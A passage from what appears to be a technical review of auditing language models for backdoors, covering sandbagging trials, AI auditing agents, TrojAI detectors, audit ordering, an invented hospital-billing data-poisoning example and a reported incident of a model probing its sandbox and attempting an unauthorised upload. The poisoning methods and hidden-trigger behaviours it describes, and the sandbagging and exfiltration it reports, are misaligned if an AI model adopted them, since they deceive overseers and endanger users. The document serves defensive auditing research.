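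The trial included no clean models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a trial that did include them, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team supplied five models. It had made two do badly on some capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

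These two models are closer to backdoored ones because a string in the prompt changes what they do. Unlike backdoored models, though, they behave badly by default and stop when given the password. The blue team could see the low scores from the start and had to decide whether a model was hiding an ability or lacked it.

The blue team had 160 person-hours, the models' test results, and a weaker reference model it knew was clean. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and flagging all three harmless models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it identified the underperformer it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

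The blue team had relied too much on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the distracting habits made harmless models look suspicious. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperformers. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it worked better as a remedy than as a way to detect underperformance. One blue team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate. But three of the four errors in the first phase were false alarms, which a trial without harmless models could not have revealed.

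### AI agents as auditors

Trials with people take a lot of work and are hard to repeat. Evan Hubinger told VentureBeat that making the model with the hidden objective was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". A team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents as investigators. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*.

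The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Every model was then trained not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on something like a semantic trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another inserts messages about AI welfare only when the context suggests it is writing training data for other models.

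The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
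| Model-written user turns, with contexts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefills written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model improved results by writing up to 100 varied prompts at once. Tools that read or changed activations never did as well overall as the top three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

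The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered even more. Text completion with the helper model succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

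Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of runs, agents that had text completion without the helper never used text completion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions.

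A tool can also distract an agent from a method that works. Agents identified one model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's results, but in only 37 of 64 with them, partly because they did much less testing of their own. Petri's results did help agents find another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

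The most encouraging result for backdoor audits came from the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. Agents using the helper and user turns written by the target model identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The target wrote messages that contained its own trigger, from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies. However, these two versions had the weaker training against confession, and the same technique did not expose Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty without a suspect's name.

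The benchmark favours the auditor in several ways. Every target had a planted behaviour and the agent got ten guesses, so there is no false-alarm rate. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably use the tools better.

### Automated detectors

The largest blind trial tested programs rather than people or agents. From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The organisers released some for practice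 and kept the others hidden on government servers. Research teams submitted programs that scored each hidden model without anyone looking at it. The teams had no access to the models' training data, so the results cover only one part of a full audit.

In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, four teams achieved a perfect AUROC on 12 test models. One of them used BAIT, Shen and colleagues' search for fixed payloads. The backdoors were easy to find because the models had practically memorised them. For example, a model given the word "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

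The organisers then planted payloads with no fixed wording. For example, a model might answer a question correctly and then advertise a made-up product related to it. In the next detection round, with 136 test models, AUROC fell below 0.6. The detectors' cross-entropy, a score that penalises confident mistakes, was above 1.0. This was worse than the score from giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, which is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

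Even in the first round, the perfect scores depended on strong backdoors. The organisers had left out models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 of the excluded models, results varied widely, and the worst did no better than chance. But weak backdoors are not always harder to detect. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUROC for weak backdoors was less than 0.05.

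Many detectors also overfit the practice models. In one image round, a team's early programs did very well on the practice models but badly on the hidden ones. Several programs that did well in their own round did poorly on models from other rounds. False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that work much like triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are still an unsolved security problem.

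### How realistic are the test models?

Hughes and colleagues, who built the ToxScreen benchmark, criticise the models that researchers use to test detection, including their own. Most are fine-tunes that take little compute and connect a specific phrase to a specific behaviour. The training often damages the model so much that nobody would deploy it. A serious attacker would probably take more care, and might use the model's awareness of its situation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

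The way test models are made can make an audit look better than it is. Reese and colleagues report that detection was much easier when the organisers fine-tuned many models from one source than when they trained each from scratch, because a detector could concentrate on what had changed. In one set of TrojAI language models, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the payload always came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The researchers built these probes with known triggers, so an auditor should expect to do worse than even the lower figure.

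Most test models also don't deliberately try to mislead the auditor. When Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) set up the audited model to do this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, audits became less accurate.

The same shortcuts can also make an audit look worse than it is. A cleaner backdoor's trigger might stand out more than those in ToxScreen's damaged models, because fewer random tokens would have the same effect as the trigger. In the sandbagging trial, the red team trained its models directly to underperform. If a model came to underperform through its own reasoning instead, its written reasoning might reveal the plan to a monitor.

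Hughes and colleagues still think simple backdoors are a useful test, because a method that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is convincing when the harder case gives the method less evidence. For example, a search that can't recover a one-word trigger is unlikely to recover a trigger that is an idea. The argument is weaker when the method fails because of damage found only in models fine-tuned with little compute.

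Success on easy cases is much weaker evidence about a method than failure. TrojAI's detectors went from perfect scores to nearly random ones when the payload changed, and the success rate of AuditBench's best tool fell by more than half when the training method changed. Simple test models are therefore best for eliminating methods. Before relying on a method that passes, an auditor should try it on models made in several different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend.

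### Seeding an audit with known cases

Auditors can measure their own success rates, rather than rely on published ones, by including models with planted backdoors in each audit. Someone outside the audit team makes several backdoored copies of the candidate model and an equal number of matched clean controls. The team receives these and the candidate under neutral labels, and gives each model the same tests and the same amount of time. It commits to a written verdict on every model before learning which ones had planted backdoors. The team's miss rate is the share of backdoored copies it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean controls it flags.

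The person making the copies should confirm that each backdoor works, since a team can't be blamed for missing one that doesn't. The sandbagging trial similarly required an underperforming model to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The clean controls need as much additional training as the backdoored copies, and some should have harmless oddities. Otherwise the team could tell the two groups apart by signs that have nothing to do with backdoors. Each audit also needs new triggers and payloads, or the team will adapt to the old ones as TrojAI's detectors did.

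The controls are clean only in that nobody has added a backdoor to them. If the candidate already has one, every copy will probably inherit it. A suspicious behaviour that appears in all the copies may therefore come from the candidate and should not count as a simple false alarm.

Anthropic has tested its own audits in a similar way, with a blind trial on three versions of an internal model trained to sabotage the company. These models deleted data or made damaging changes to code when used inside Anthropic, but generally behaved normally elsewhere. Like a backdoor, the sabotage depended on a condition. But Anthropic had not trained the models to hide the sabotage or evade the audit, so missing them would be stronger evidence that the audit was bad than catching them would be that it was good.

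Suppose that a team catches 18 of 20 backdoored copies. The observed detection rate p̂ is 0.9, but 20 cases leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of copies and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 20, the range is about 70% to 97%. The team's true miss rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 30%. If it also passes all 20 clean controls, its false-alarm rate is probably below about 14%.

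Testing more copies narrows the interval slowly. Catching 180 of 200 backdoored copies would give an interval of about 85% to 93%. At 32 person-hours per model, the limit in the first phase of the sandbagging trial, even 20 backdoored copies and 20 controls would take 1,280 person-hours. A team could spread this work over five successive audits, with four backdoored copies and four controls in each, and pool the results if its methods stayed much the same. It could also test far more copies with automated tools, but that would measure the tools' performance and not that of the people who interpret their output.

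An overall rate can also hide a weakness against one type of trigger. If ten of the 20 backdoors had fixed strings as triggers and the team caught them all, it caught only eight of the ten with semantic triggers. The interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%, so the true rate for semantic triggers could be about one in two. The team should report the rate for each type separately and include more backdoors of the types it finds hardest to catch.

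The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among similar cases. Testing 20 backdoored models made with the same recipe is closer to repeating one test 20 times than to running 20 different tests. The interval also doesn't account for attack methods that nobody thought to include in the trial. A team that catches 90% of planted backdoors triggered by fixed phrases and topics hasn't measured its detection rate for secret loyalties unless it planted some of those too.

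## In what order should the stages run?

Stages that produce hypotheses should usually come before stages that check them. Data inspection, trigger searches and comparison with a reference model can all produce hypotheses. Behavioural tests rarely do, but they are good for checking one. If an auditor runs behavioural tests first, finds nothing and then comes across a suspicious training example, they have to test again. Reading the data first may avoid that second round.

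The best evidence for this comes from Lamerton and Roger. Their static tests did not detect the secret loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name, which their dataset monitor could have supplied. They conclude that monitoring the data is a primary line of defence.

A poisoned example also shows the auditor what kind of conversation to write. The three models that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted poison still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of new conversations that followed the same pattern as the training data. But when Petri's auditor was given both the name and the condition and wrote its own conversations, the loyalty appeared in only three of 60. Without an example to imitate, an auditor could easily have dismissed the right hypothesis.

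### How much the order matters

Suppose that data inspection gives a usable lead for 60% of backdoored models, and that behavioural tests expose 5% of backdoors without a lead and 70% with one. If the auditor inspects the data first, the tests then expose

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 44%.

If the auditor runs the tests before the data inspection, the tests expose backdoors in 5% of the models. The inspection then produces untested leads for another 57%, and rerunning the tests on those leads brings the total exposed to about 45%. The order therefore makes almost no difference if the auditor is always willing to rerun the tests, but a very large difference if time runs out after a single pass.

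The order also affects how long the audit takes. If the stages don't affect one another and the audit ends as soon as one of them finds a backdoor, the average time is shortest when the stages run in descending order of p/t, where p is the chance that a stage finds the backdoor and t is the time it takes. For example, one stage might take one day and find 40% of backdoors, and another might take five days and find 60%. On a backdoored model, the audit would take an average of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 days with the short stage first and 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4 days with the long stage first.

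This saving is small when backdoors are rare. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor, the other 99 go through both stages in either order, and the average saving is 0.014 days per audit. Quick checks are worth running first mainly when they can end an audit for another reason, such as a file with the wrong hash, or when the auditor has thousands of adapters to screen.

A benchmark run takes few resources, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor with a rare trigger, no matter how early it is run. Developers should run benchmarks for other purposes and give a normal score no weight in the search for backdoors.

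### The full workflow

This workflow is for a developer with the data, the weights and enough computing power to train controls.

| Step | Input | Output | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model and the feared behaviours | Every file that will ship; a threat model | Hashes of the files; a ranked list of payloads and possible beneficiaries | Every file has a hash and the list is final |
| Check provenance and data | Inventory, training logs, datasets | Unexplained gaps; suspicious samples | Each source has had the amount of checking set in advance |
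| Compare with a reference and search for triggers | Weights, reference model, ordinary prompts | Candidate strings and themes | A repeat run adds no new themes, or the computing budget runs out |
| Run targeted behavioural tests | Candidates from the data, comparison and search | Payload rate with and without each candidate | Each candidate and its close variants have had a fixed number of prompts |
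| Score the same runs with probes | Activations from the targeted tests | More prompts that may contain the trigger | The highest-ranked new prompts show nothing new |
| Repeat on matched clean controls | The same prompts; control models | Difference in payload rate | The difference is clear, or too small to matter |
| Return to the data | Any trigger or payload found | Related samples and their source | A full pass produces no new candidates |

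The order is not strict. If data inspection turns up a strong lead, the auditor should run behavioural tests on it right away, because the result may change what to look for in the rest of the data. The auditor should still finish the inspection afterwards, since a model can have more than one backdoor.

Pinning down the exact model takes more than recording a checkpoint's name. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and identified five malicious models. The main campaign hid malware in the model files and activated it later by changing the chat template, the text that software wraps around each message. An auditor who had hashed only the weights would have missed the change.

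The audited copy should also match the one that users will run. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends auditing the quantised model in its final configuration, because a backdoor may be inactive at full precision. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows that identical weights can also behave differently on different hardware, so at least the targeted tests should run on the type of machine that will serve the model.

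A digital signature doesn't remove the need for these checks. Speakers at a November 2026 conference of OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, pointed out that a signed manifest proves who published a model but not what its weights contain. They had built a backdoor by inserting a small block of extra weights between two layers of a Cisco security model. The auditor should therefore compare the model's list of layers with the published design as well as checking its hashes.

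Whether to read the data before comparing models depends on the dataset. In a small fine-tuning set, several per cent of the examples may be poisoned, so reading a sample from each supplier can quickly produce a lead. Poison may be far rarer in a pretraining set, and a monitor like Lamerton and Roger's would flag more harmless documents than anyone could follow up. It is then better to compare the models first and search the data for themes that stand out in the comparison.

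The methods in the comparison and search step hardly depend on one another, so the auditor can start with the one that needs the least computing. Searching for a fixed payload takes minutes on some models, whereas training a reference model to imitate the suspect model takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run.

The auditor should decide beforehand how many prompts to use in the targeted tests. Suppose a trigger raises the share of programs with a security flaw from 10% to 40%. About 30 prompts with the trigger and 30 without give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Testing 100 candidate triggers requires a stricter threshold to avoid several false positives, which raises the number to about 70 of each, or only 14,000 short programs in total.

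Probes come after the targeted tests because a probe built from real examples of the trigger should work better than a generic one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by changing the activations. A direction built from generic questions about dangerous behaviour, like those in Anthropic's defection probes, worked no better than a random direction, while one built from the trigger worked better. This is only indirect support, because the experiment tested control rather than detection. Still, an auditor who has a candidate that produces the payload can build a specific probe with almost no extra work and use it to find other prompts with the same effect.

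Controls come late in the workflow because the developer first needs to know which data to leave out. Training a control before there is any suspicion could mean training one for every supplier. An auditor with a large budget may still want a few controls from the start, to see which themes stand out in any model of this kind.

### When to test behaviour first

There are also good reasons to run behavioural tests before data inspection. A few hundred prompts cost very little, need no weights or data, and can expose faults that matter more often than backdoors do. Some conditional behaviour is also easy to trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that certain politically sensitive subjects led DeepSeek-R1 to write more vulnerable code. The security company found this by testing the model's output, without searching the training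 data, though the tests don't show that anyone planted the behaviour.

White-box tools can also distract an auditor, as they sometimes distracted the AI agents that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. But many of the behaviours in their benchmark appeared in ordinary conversations, which gave behavioural tests an advantage.

Starting with behavioural tests is right when the auditor can only query the model, already has a specific suspicion, or expects a behaviour that shows up often. It is also right when the release is hours away, because targeted tests for the few worst possibilities are more useful than a data inspection there isn't time to finish.

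A full audit can start with a short behavioural pass before the main workflow. A few hundred ordinary prompts will probably expose a careless backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger. But auditors can become attached to what they see early. The blue team in the sandbagging trial did this with transcripts, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agents sometimes did it with Petri's results. The auditor should therefore limit the opening pass, record the results, and go on to the data whether or not the pass finds anything.

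### Auditing with less access

An outside auditor who has the weights but not the training data can still compare the model with a public base model, let the audited model write freely in case it leaks poisoned examples, and search for fixed payloads. These methods replace data inspection as the source of hypotheses. The auditor then runs the targeted tests and builds probes from any candidates that work.

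The weak point is the control, because an auditor without the original data can't train the same model with the poison left out. The public base model and other fine-tunes of it are rough substitutes, but they will differ from the suspect model for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If a candidate trigger works, the auditor can ask the developer to search the data for it, which is a much smaller request than asking for the whole dataset.

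A customer who can only query the model through an interface has to start from a threat model that lists who might have influenced the model, who would gain, and which of the customer's own uses would be worth attacking. The customer then tests those cases and compares the answers with those to matched prompts that name a different person, company or subject. If the provider returns token probabilities, the customer can also search for a fixed payload.

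For models that classify text, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes a check that takes one query per input. The model outputs a short reason with its label, and the check measures whether that reason is grounded in the input. If a trigger determined the label, the reason may have little to do with what the text says. The check must be calibrated on a small set of clean examples. It screens inputs as they arrive, so it can catch a trigger in use but does not search for one before release.

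A customer's one advantage is knowing how the model will be used. A bank that tests a model on its own work covers a tiny share of all possible prompts, but those are the prompts that can harm the bank. The result is useful to the bank but can't certify the model for anyone else. The customer should also rerun the tests regularly, in case the provider has updated the model.

### What three all-clears are worth

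Suppose that an audit has three stages, which catch 60%, 50% and 40% of backdoors. If their misses are independent, the share of backdoors that all three miss is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%.

Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that 30% of backdoors are invisible to every stage, and that misses are independent among the rest. To keep the same overall rates, the stages must catch about 86%, 71% and 57% of the visible backdoors. The combined miss rate is then

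0.3 + 0.7 × (0.14 × 0.29 × 0.43) ≈ 31%.

Each stage has the same detection rate in both cases, so the auditor can't tell which case applies by measuring the stages separately. Without an assumption about how the misses overlap, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%, the miss rate of the best stage.

Suppose that 1% of models have backdoors and that each stage raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models, independently of the others. Of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and 9,900 are clean.

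| | Independent misses | 30% invisible to all stages |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass all three stages | 12 | 31 |
| Clean models that pass all three stages | 8,488 | 8,488 |
| Chance that a model with an all-clear has a backdoor | 0.14% | 0.37% |

Both percentages are low mostly because the starting figure was only 1%. An all-clear divides the odds of a backdoor by about seven in the independent case and by less than three in the other. If an auditor had started at 20%, perhaps because an insider had access to the weights, the probability after an all-clear would still be about 3% in the first case and 8% in the second.

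Nobody has a reliable figure for how many models have backdoors. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models, or about 1.5 per million repositories, which is far below 1%. But it checked for malicious files and templates, and could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The right starting figure also depends on the model, since an attacker has much more reason to target one used by banks or governments than a random upload.

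If 30% of backdoors are invisible to all three stages, improving those stages until they caught every other backdoor would lower the combined miss rate only from 31% to 30%. Adding a fourth stage that caught a third of the invisible backdoors would instead lower it to about 21%. An auditor therefore gains more by adding a method that fails for different reasons than by running another version of an existing one.

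Stages could fail on the same backdoor for several plausible reasons. If poisoned examples look normal to a reader, the payload may look normal in a test as well. Draganov and colleagues studied poisoned data that data-level defences had missed, and found that behavioural audits did much worse on conditional versions of the resulting backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that a backdoor can work through the model's normal machinery. If so, methods that look for unusual activations would miss some backdoors, which could affect both filters on the training data and detectors on the finished model.

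Not knowing which name to test can have the same effect. One type of backdoor in the ToxScreen benchmark made models speak badly of a particular public figure whenever he came up. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their benchmark because it has no inserted word to search for, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that person has no reason to ask about him. Not knowing whom the backdoor targets would also weaken a data filter that needs a description of the attack and a probe that needs triggered prompts.

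An attacker may not be able to exploit every blind spot at once. When Hughes and colleagues tried to make models look unchanged on clean inputs, backdoors that suppress refusals mostly stopped working, succeeding about 9% of the time on average, against 39% for comparable models. Backdoors that produced negative answers survived much better. Hiding from one stage can therefore make a backdoor less effective, but an auditor shouldn't rely on this.

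A team can measure the overlap by recording which stages catch each planted backdoor in a seeded audit. Out of 20 backdoored copies, all three stages would miss an average of 2.4 if their misses were independent and 6.2 if 30% of backdoors were invisible to every stage. One audit can't reliably distinguish these cases, but pooling the results of several should. The team should also check what the missed backdoors have in common, since that may suggest which kind of method to add.

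False alarms also add up. The chance that a clean model raises at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Of the 10,000 models, about 1,412 clean ones would raise an alarm, along with 88 or 69 backdoored ones, so only about one in 20 of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

One option is to act only when two stages raise alarms. If misses are independent, this cuts false alarms to about 72 but catches only 50 of the 100 backdoored models. The workflow instead treats an alarm from any stage as a lead and tests it. If the follow-up test confirms 90% of real leads and 1% of false ones, 79 backdoored models and 14 clean ones remain flagged. This catches more backdoors with fewer false alarms, which is the main statistical reason to form hypotheses first and then test them instead of counting the stages as votes.

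The 90% confirmation rate may be too optimistic. It would be roughly right for a fixed phrase that the auditor has recovered exactly, but much too high for a secret loyalty that appears in three of 60 conversations. If the follow-up test confirmed only 30% of real leads, it would catch 26 of the 100 backdoors, fewer than the voting rule. A lead that fails its first test therefore needs testing with more varied prompts before the auditor drops it.

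### An illustration: the hospital billing model

In this invented example, a company fine-tunes a public coding model with 8 billion parameters on 200,000 conversations, 20,000 from each of ten suppliers. One supplier's file contains 600 conversations in which a user asks for hospital billing software. The assistant replies with working code that leaves out the check on who may open a patient's account. The trigger is the subject of the request, and no particular word appears in all 600 conversations.

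The finished model omits the check in about 40% of the billing programs it writes. It also omits the check in about 10% of similar programs on other subjects, because it sometimes makes ordinary errors.

The model passes every surface scan. The malware scan finds no malicious code, the model refuses harmful requests, and its benchmark score is normal because its programs give the right output. If one coding request in 50,000 concerns hospital billing, a suite of 2,000 prompts has only a 4% chance of including one. Even if the suite did include one, a single flawed program would look like another ordinary mistake.

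The auditor starts with the data, drawing 1,000 conversations from each supplier. A program that looks for security flaws flags about 5% of harmless conversations and detects the missing check in about 20% of poisoned ones. It flags about 54 conversations in the bad supplier's sample. The auditor would expect 50 if all the conversations were harmless, so the difference is too small to raise suspicion.

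The auditor then sorts the flagged conversations by subject. The program has flagged six of the 30 conversations about hospital billing, when one or two would be normal. This first clue is weak, because ten suppliers and 24 subjects make 240 combinations, and about one of them would look this unusual by chance.

Next, the auditor trains the public base model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary coding prompts, then ranks 500 groups of prompts by how much the two models' outputs still differ. "Medical records" ranks fourth and "online payments" ninth. The other eight groups in the top ten have harmless explanations, such as the company's own formatting rules. If the ranking were random, at least one of these two groups would reach the top ten about 4% of the time. Neither result is convincing by itself, but both point to the same subject.

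The search for leaked triggers finds nothing because the poisoned conversations share an idea rather than a specific string. The search for a fixed payload also fails because the flawed code is different each time.

For the targeted test, the auditor writes 70 requests for hospital billing software and 70 for software that collects library fines. The check is missing from 28 of the hospital programs and 7 of the library programs, a difference far too large to be chance. A probe built from these prompts then ranks 100,000 earlier coding requests. Several requests for pharmacy software rank near the top, and further tests show that they also produce the flaw, so the trigger is broader than the data suggested.

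The company trains a control model without the suspect supplier's file. This model omits the check in six of the 70 hospital programs, about the normal rate. The auditor then searches the full dataset by subject and finds all 600 poisoned conversations. The flaw detector would have recognised only about 120 of them.

If the auditor had started with behavioural tests, the 2,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly have revealed nothing, and a generic probe on the same prompts would have had no triggered request to score. With time for only these two stages, the auditor would have passed the model. With time to inspect the data as well, the auditor would have reached the same answer as before, but would have needed a second round of tests.

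Comparing the models first would have worked well. The auditor could then have searched the data for all ten themes and would probably have noticed the cluster from one supplier sooner. An outside auditor without the data could have tested each theme and each of the 45 pairs of themes with 70 prompts, for a total of 3,850 programs. The prompts combining medical records and payments would have exposed the flaw.

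With access only to the model's interface, a games company would have missed the backdoor, but a hospital might have found it fastest because it would naturally test the model on its own billing work.

The example depends on the comparison giving a useful ranking. If "medical records" had come 60th, the auditor's only lead would have been one odd group of training conversations. Testing that lead would still have taken only 140 programs, so it is worth testing even weak leads when doing so takes little work.

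### Published staged designs

Several published designs combine stages, mostly for models or adapters from public hubs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) puts malware scanning and ordinary software security first, followed by a search for triggers to find the backdoors they can't detect. This order makes sense because a malicious file can do damage as soon as the auditor loads the model.

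CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presented a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA adapters, a common type of small adapter, before deployment. Another talk at the OWASP (2026) conference described a kit that vets adapters with behavioural tests and weight checks before a developer merges them into a model.

Adapters suit staged screening because the early checks can take very little compute. The detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* separated harmless from poisoned adapters on three base models without running the model, using five statistics from each attention update. It needed 400 harmless adapters for calibration on each base model, so a hub could use it for popular base models but not for a new one with few adapters. An adapter meant for sensitive work should still go through the later stages if it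 passes, because this screen is only one kind of check.

Hughes and colleagues' combination of a token look-up and the curvature ratio also has two stages, but both concern the same candidates. The look-up runs first because it needs only the model's answers, while the curvature ratio requires many gradient calculations. Computing the ratio only for the candidates the look-up shortlists avoids most of those calculations.

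No published study appears to have compared different orders on the same models. Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew. Their results support getting a name before testing, but don't measure how order affects a whole audit. Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by giving some agents the results of earlier Petri audits. Those agents did slightly worse overall than agents that started with nothing, but all the agents could then investigate in any order.

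A direct test would randomly assign auditors to different orders, with the same tools and total time. It would need about 90 audits of backdoored models per order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. At the 32 person-hours per model that the sandbagging team had in its first phase, testing two orders would take 5,760 person-hours. AI agents could do the audits with far fewer person-hours, but the trial would still need many different backdoors, because 90 audits of one model would mostly show which order suited that model. It would also need clean models, to check whether an order that finds more backdoors also raises more false alarms.

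## What follows from an alarm or from a clean result?

Auditors can easily claim too much from either a suspicious finding or a clean result. A suspicious finding may be an ordinary fault, or a real conditional behaviour that nobody planted. A clean result covers only the files, behaviours and triggers that the auditor tested.

### When an alarm counts as a backdoor

Before calling a finding a backdoor, the auditor should show that the behaviour repeats, depends on the suspected trigger, and does not appear in matched clean controls.

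To check whether an alarm repeats, the auditor should settle on a candidate and then write new prompts to test it. When an auditor scores hundreds of candidates and keeps the highest, that score is partly due to luck, so on the prompts that raised the alarm, the effect will tend to look larger than it is.

To test whether the behaviour depends on the trigger, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect and runs them on both the suspect model and the control. This gives four payload rates:

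effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the suspect model's rates with and without the trigger, and C₁ and C₀ are the control's. In the invented hospital billing example, the suspect model left out the access check in 28 of 70 hospital programs and 7 of 70 library programs. The control left it out in 6 of 70 hospital programs. If the control also left it out in 7 of 70 library programs, the effect is (40% − 10%) − (8.6% − 10%), or about 31 percentage points. If hospital software were just harder to write, the control would do worse on it too. With 28 failures in the control's hospital programs and the same results from the suspect model, the effect would be zero.

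Some alarms come without a candidate trigger to test. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark on which some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably identified the backdoor. An auditor who has a flagged model but no trigger has good reason to search the data again or delay release. The audit report should call this an unexplained alarm, since most flagged models will be clean if backdoors are rare.

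### A conditional behaviour may have no author

A model's behaviour can pass all these tests even if nobody planted it. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the application was for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. Before naming the United States as the trigger, an auditor would want to know whether the same happens with a French or Brazilian contractor, or with any military work. Even if the effect were specific to the United States, the model could have learned it from its training text, or as a side effect of training on political subjects.

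Evidence that someone planted a backdoor has to come from somewhere other than the model's behaviour. An unexplained difference between the released weights and the stored copy is strong evidence that someone changed them. A group of training examples that teach the payload, all come from one source and have no ordinary purpose is also strong evidence. Suspicion increases if those examples sit alongside prompts that nearly match the trigger but have normal answers, because such counterexamples keep the behaviour narrow. Lamerton and Roger needed them to plant a secret loyalty in a model. But developers also write contrasting examples for honest reasons, such as teaching a model to refuse one kind of request and accept a similar one.

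In the hospital example, the targeted test shows that the model leaves out the check, and the control trained without the supplier's file shows that the file caused it. Neither shows that the supplier meant any harm. An intruder could have altered the file, or the supplier could have collected code from one badly written billing system. Only an investigation of people and access logs could establish the supplier's intent, and the audit report should not draw conclusions about it beforehand.

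### The Qwen incident of October 2026

A recent incident shows that an alarming observation can fall well short of confirming a backdoor. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, had attempted an upload to one of Alibaba's storage servers in Beijing during a test (Reuters, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). The model's task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads.

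Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that the model looked through temporary files, checked which utilities the machine had, read its network name settings, and then issued a command to upload a fixed test string. The string didn't include anything the model had just read. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* adds that, just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The test environment had no internet connection, so the upload failed.

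Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when its researchers repeated the prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. At that rate, one clean repeat is almost no evidence either way. A tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from a control model, the tester would need about 800,000 calls to each model, even if the control never attempted an upload.

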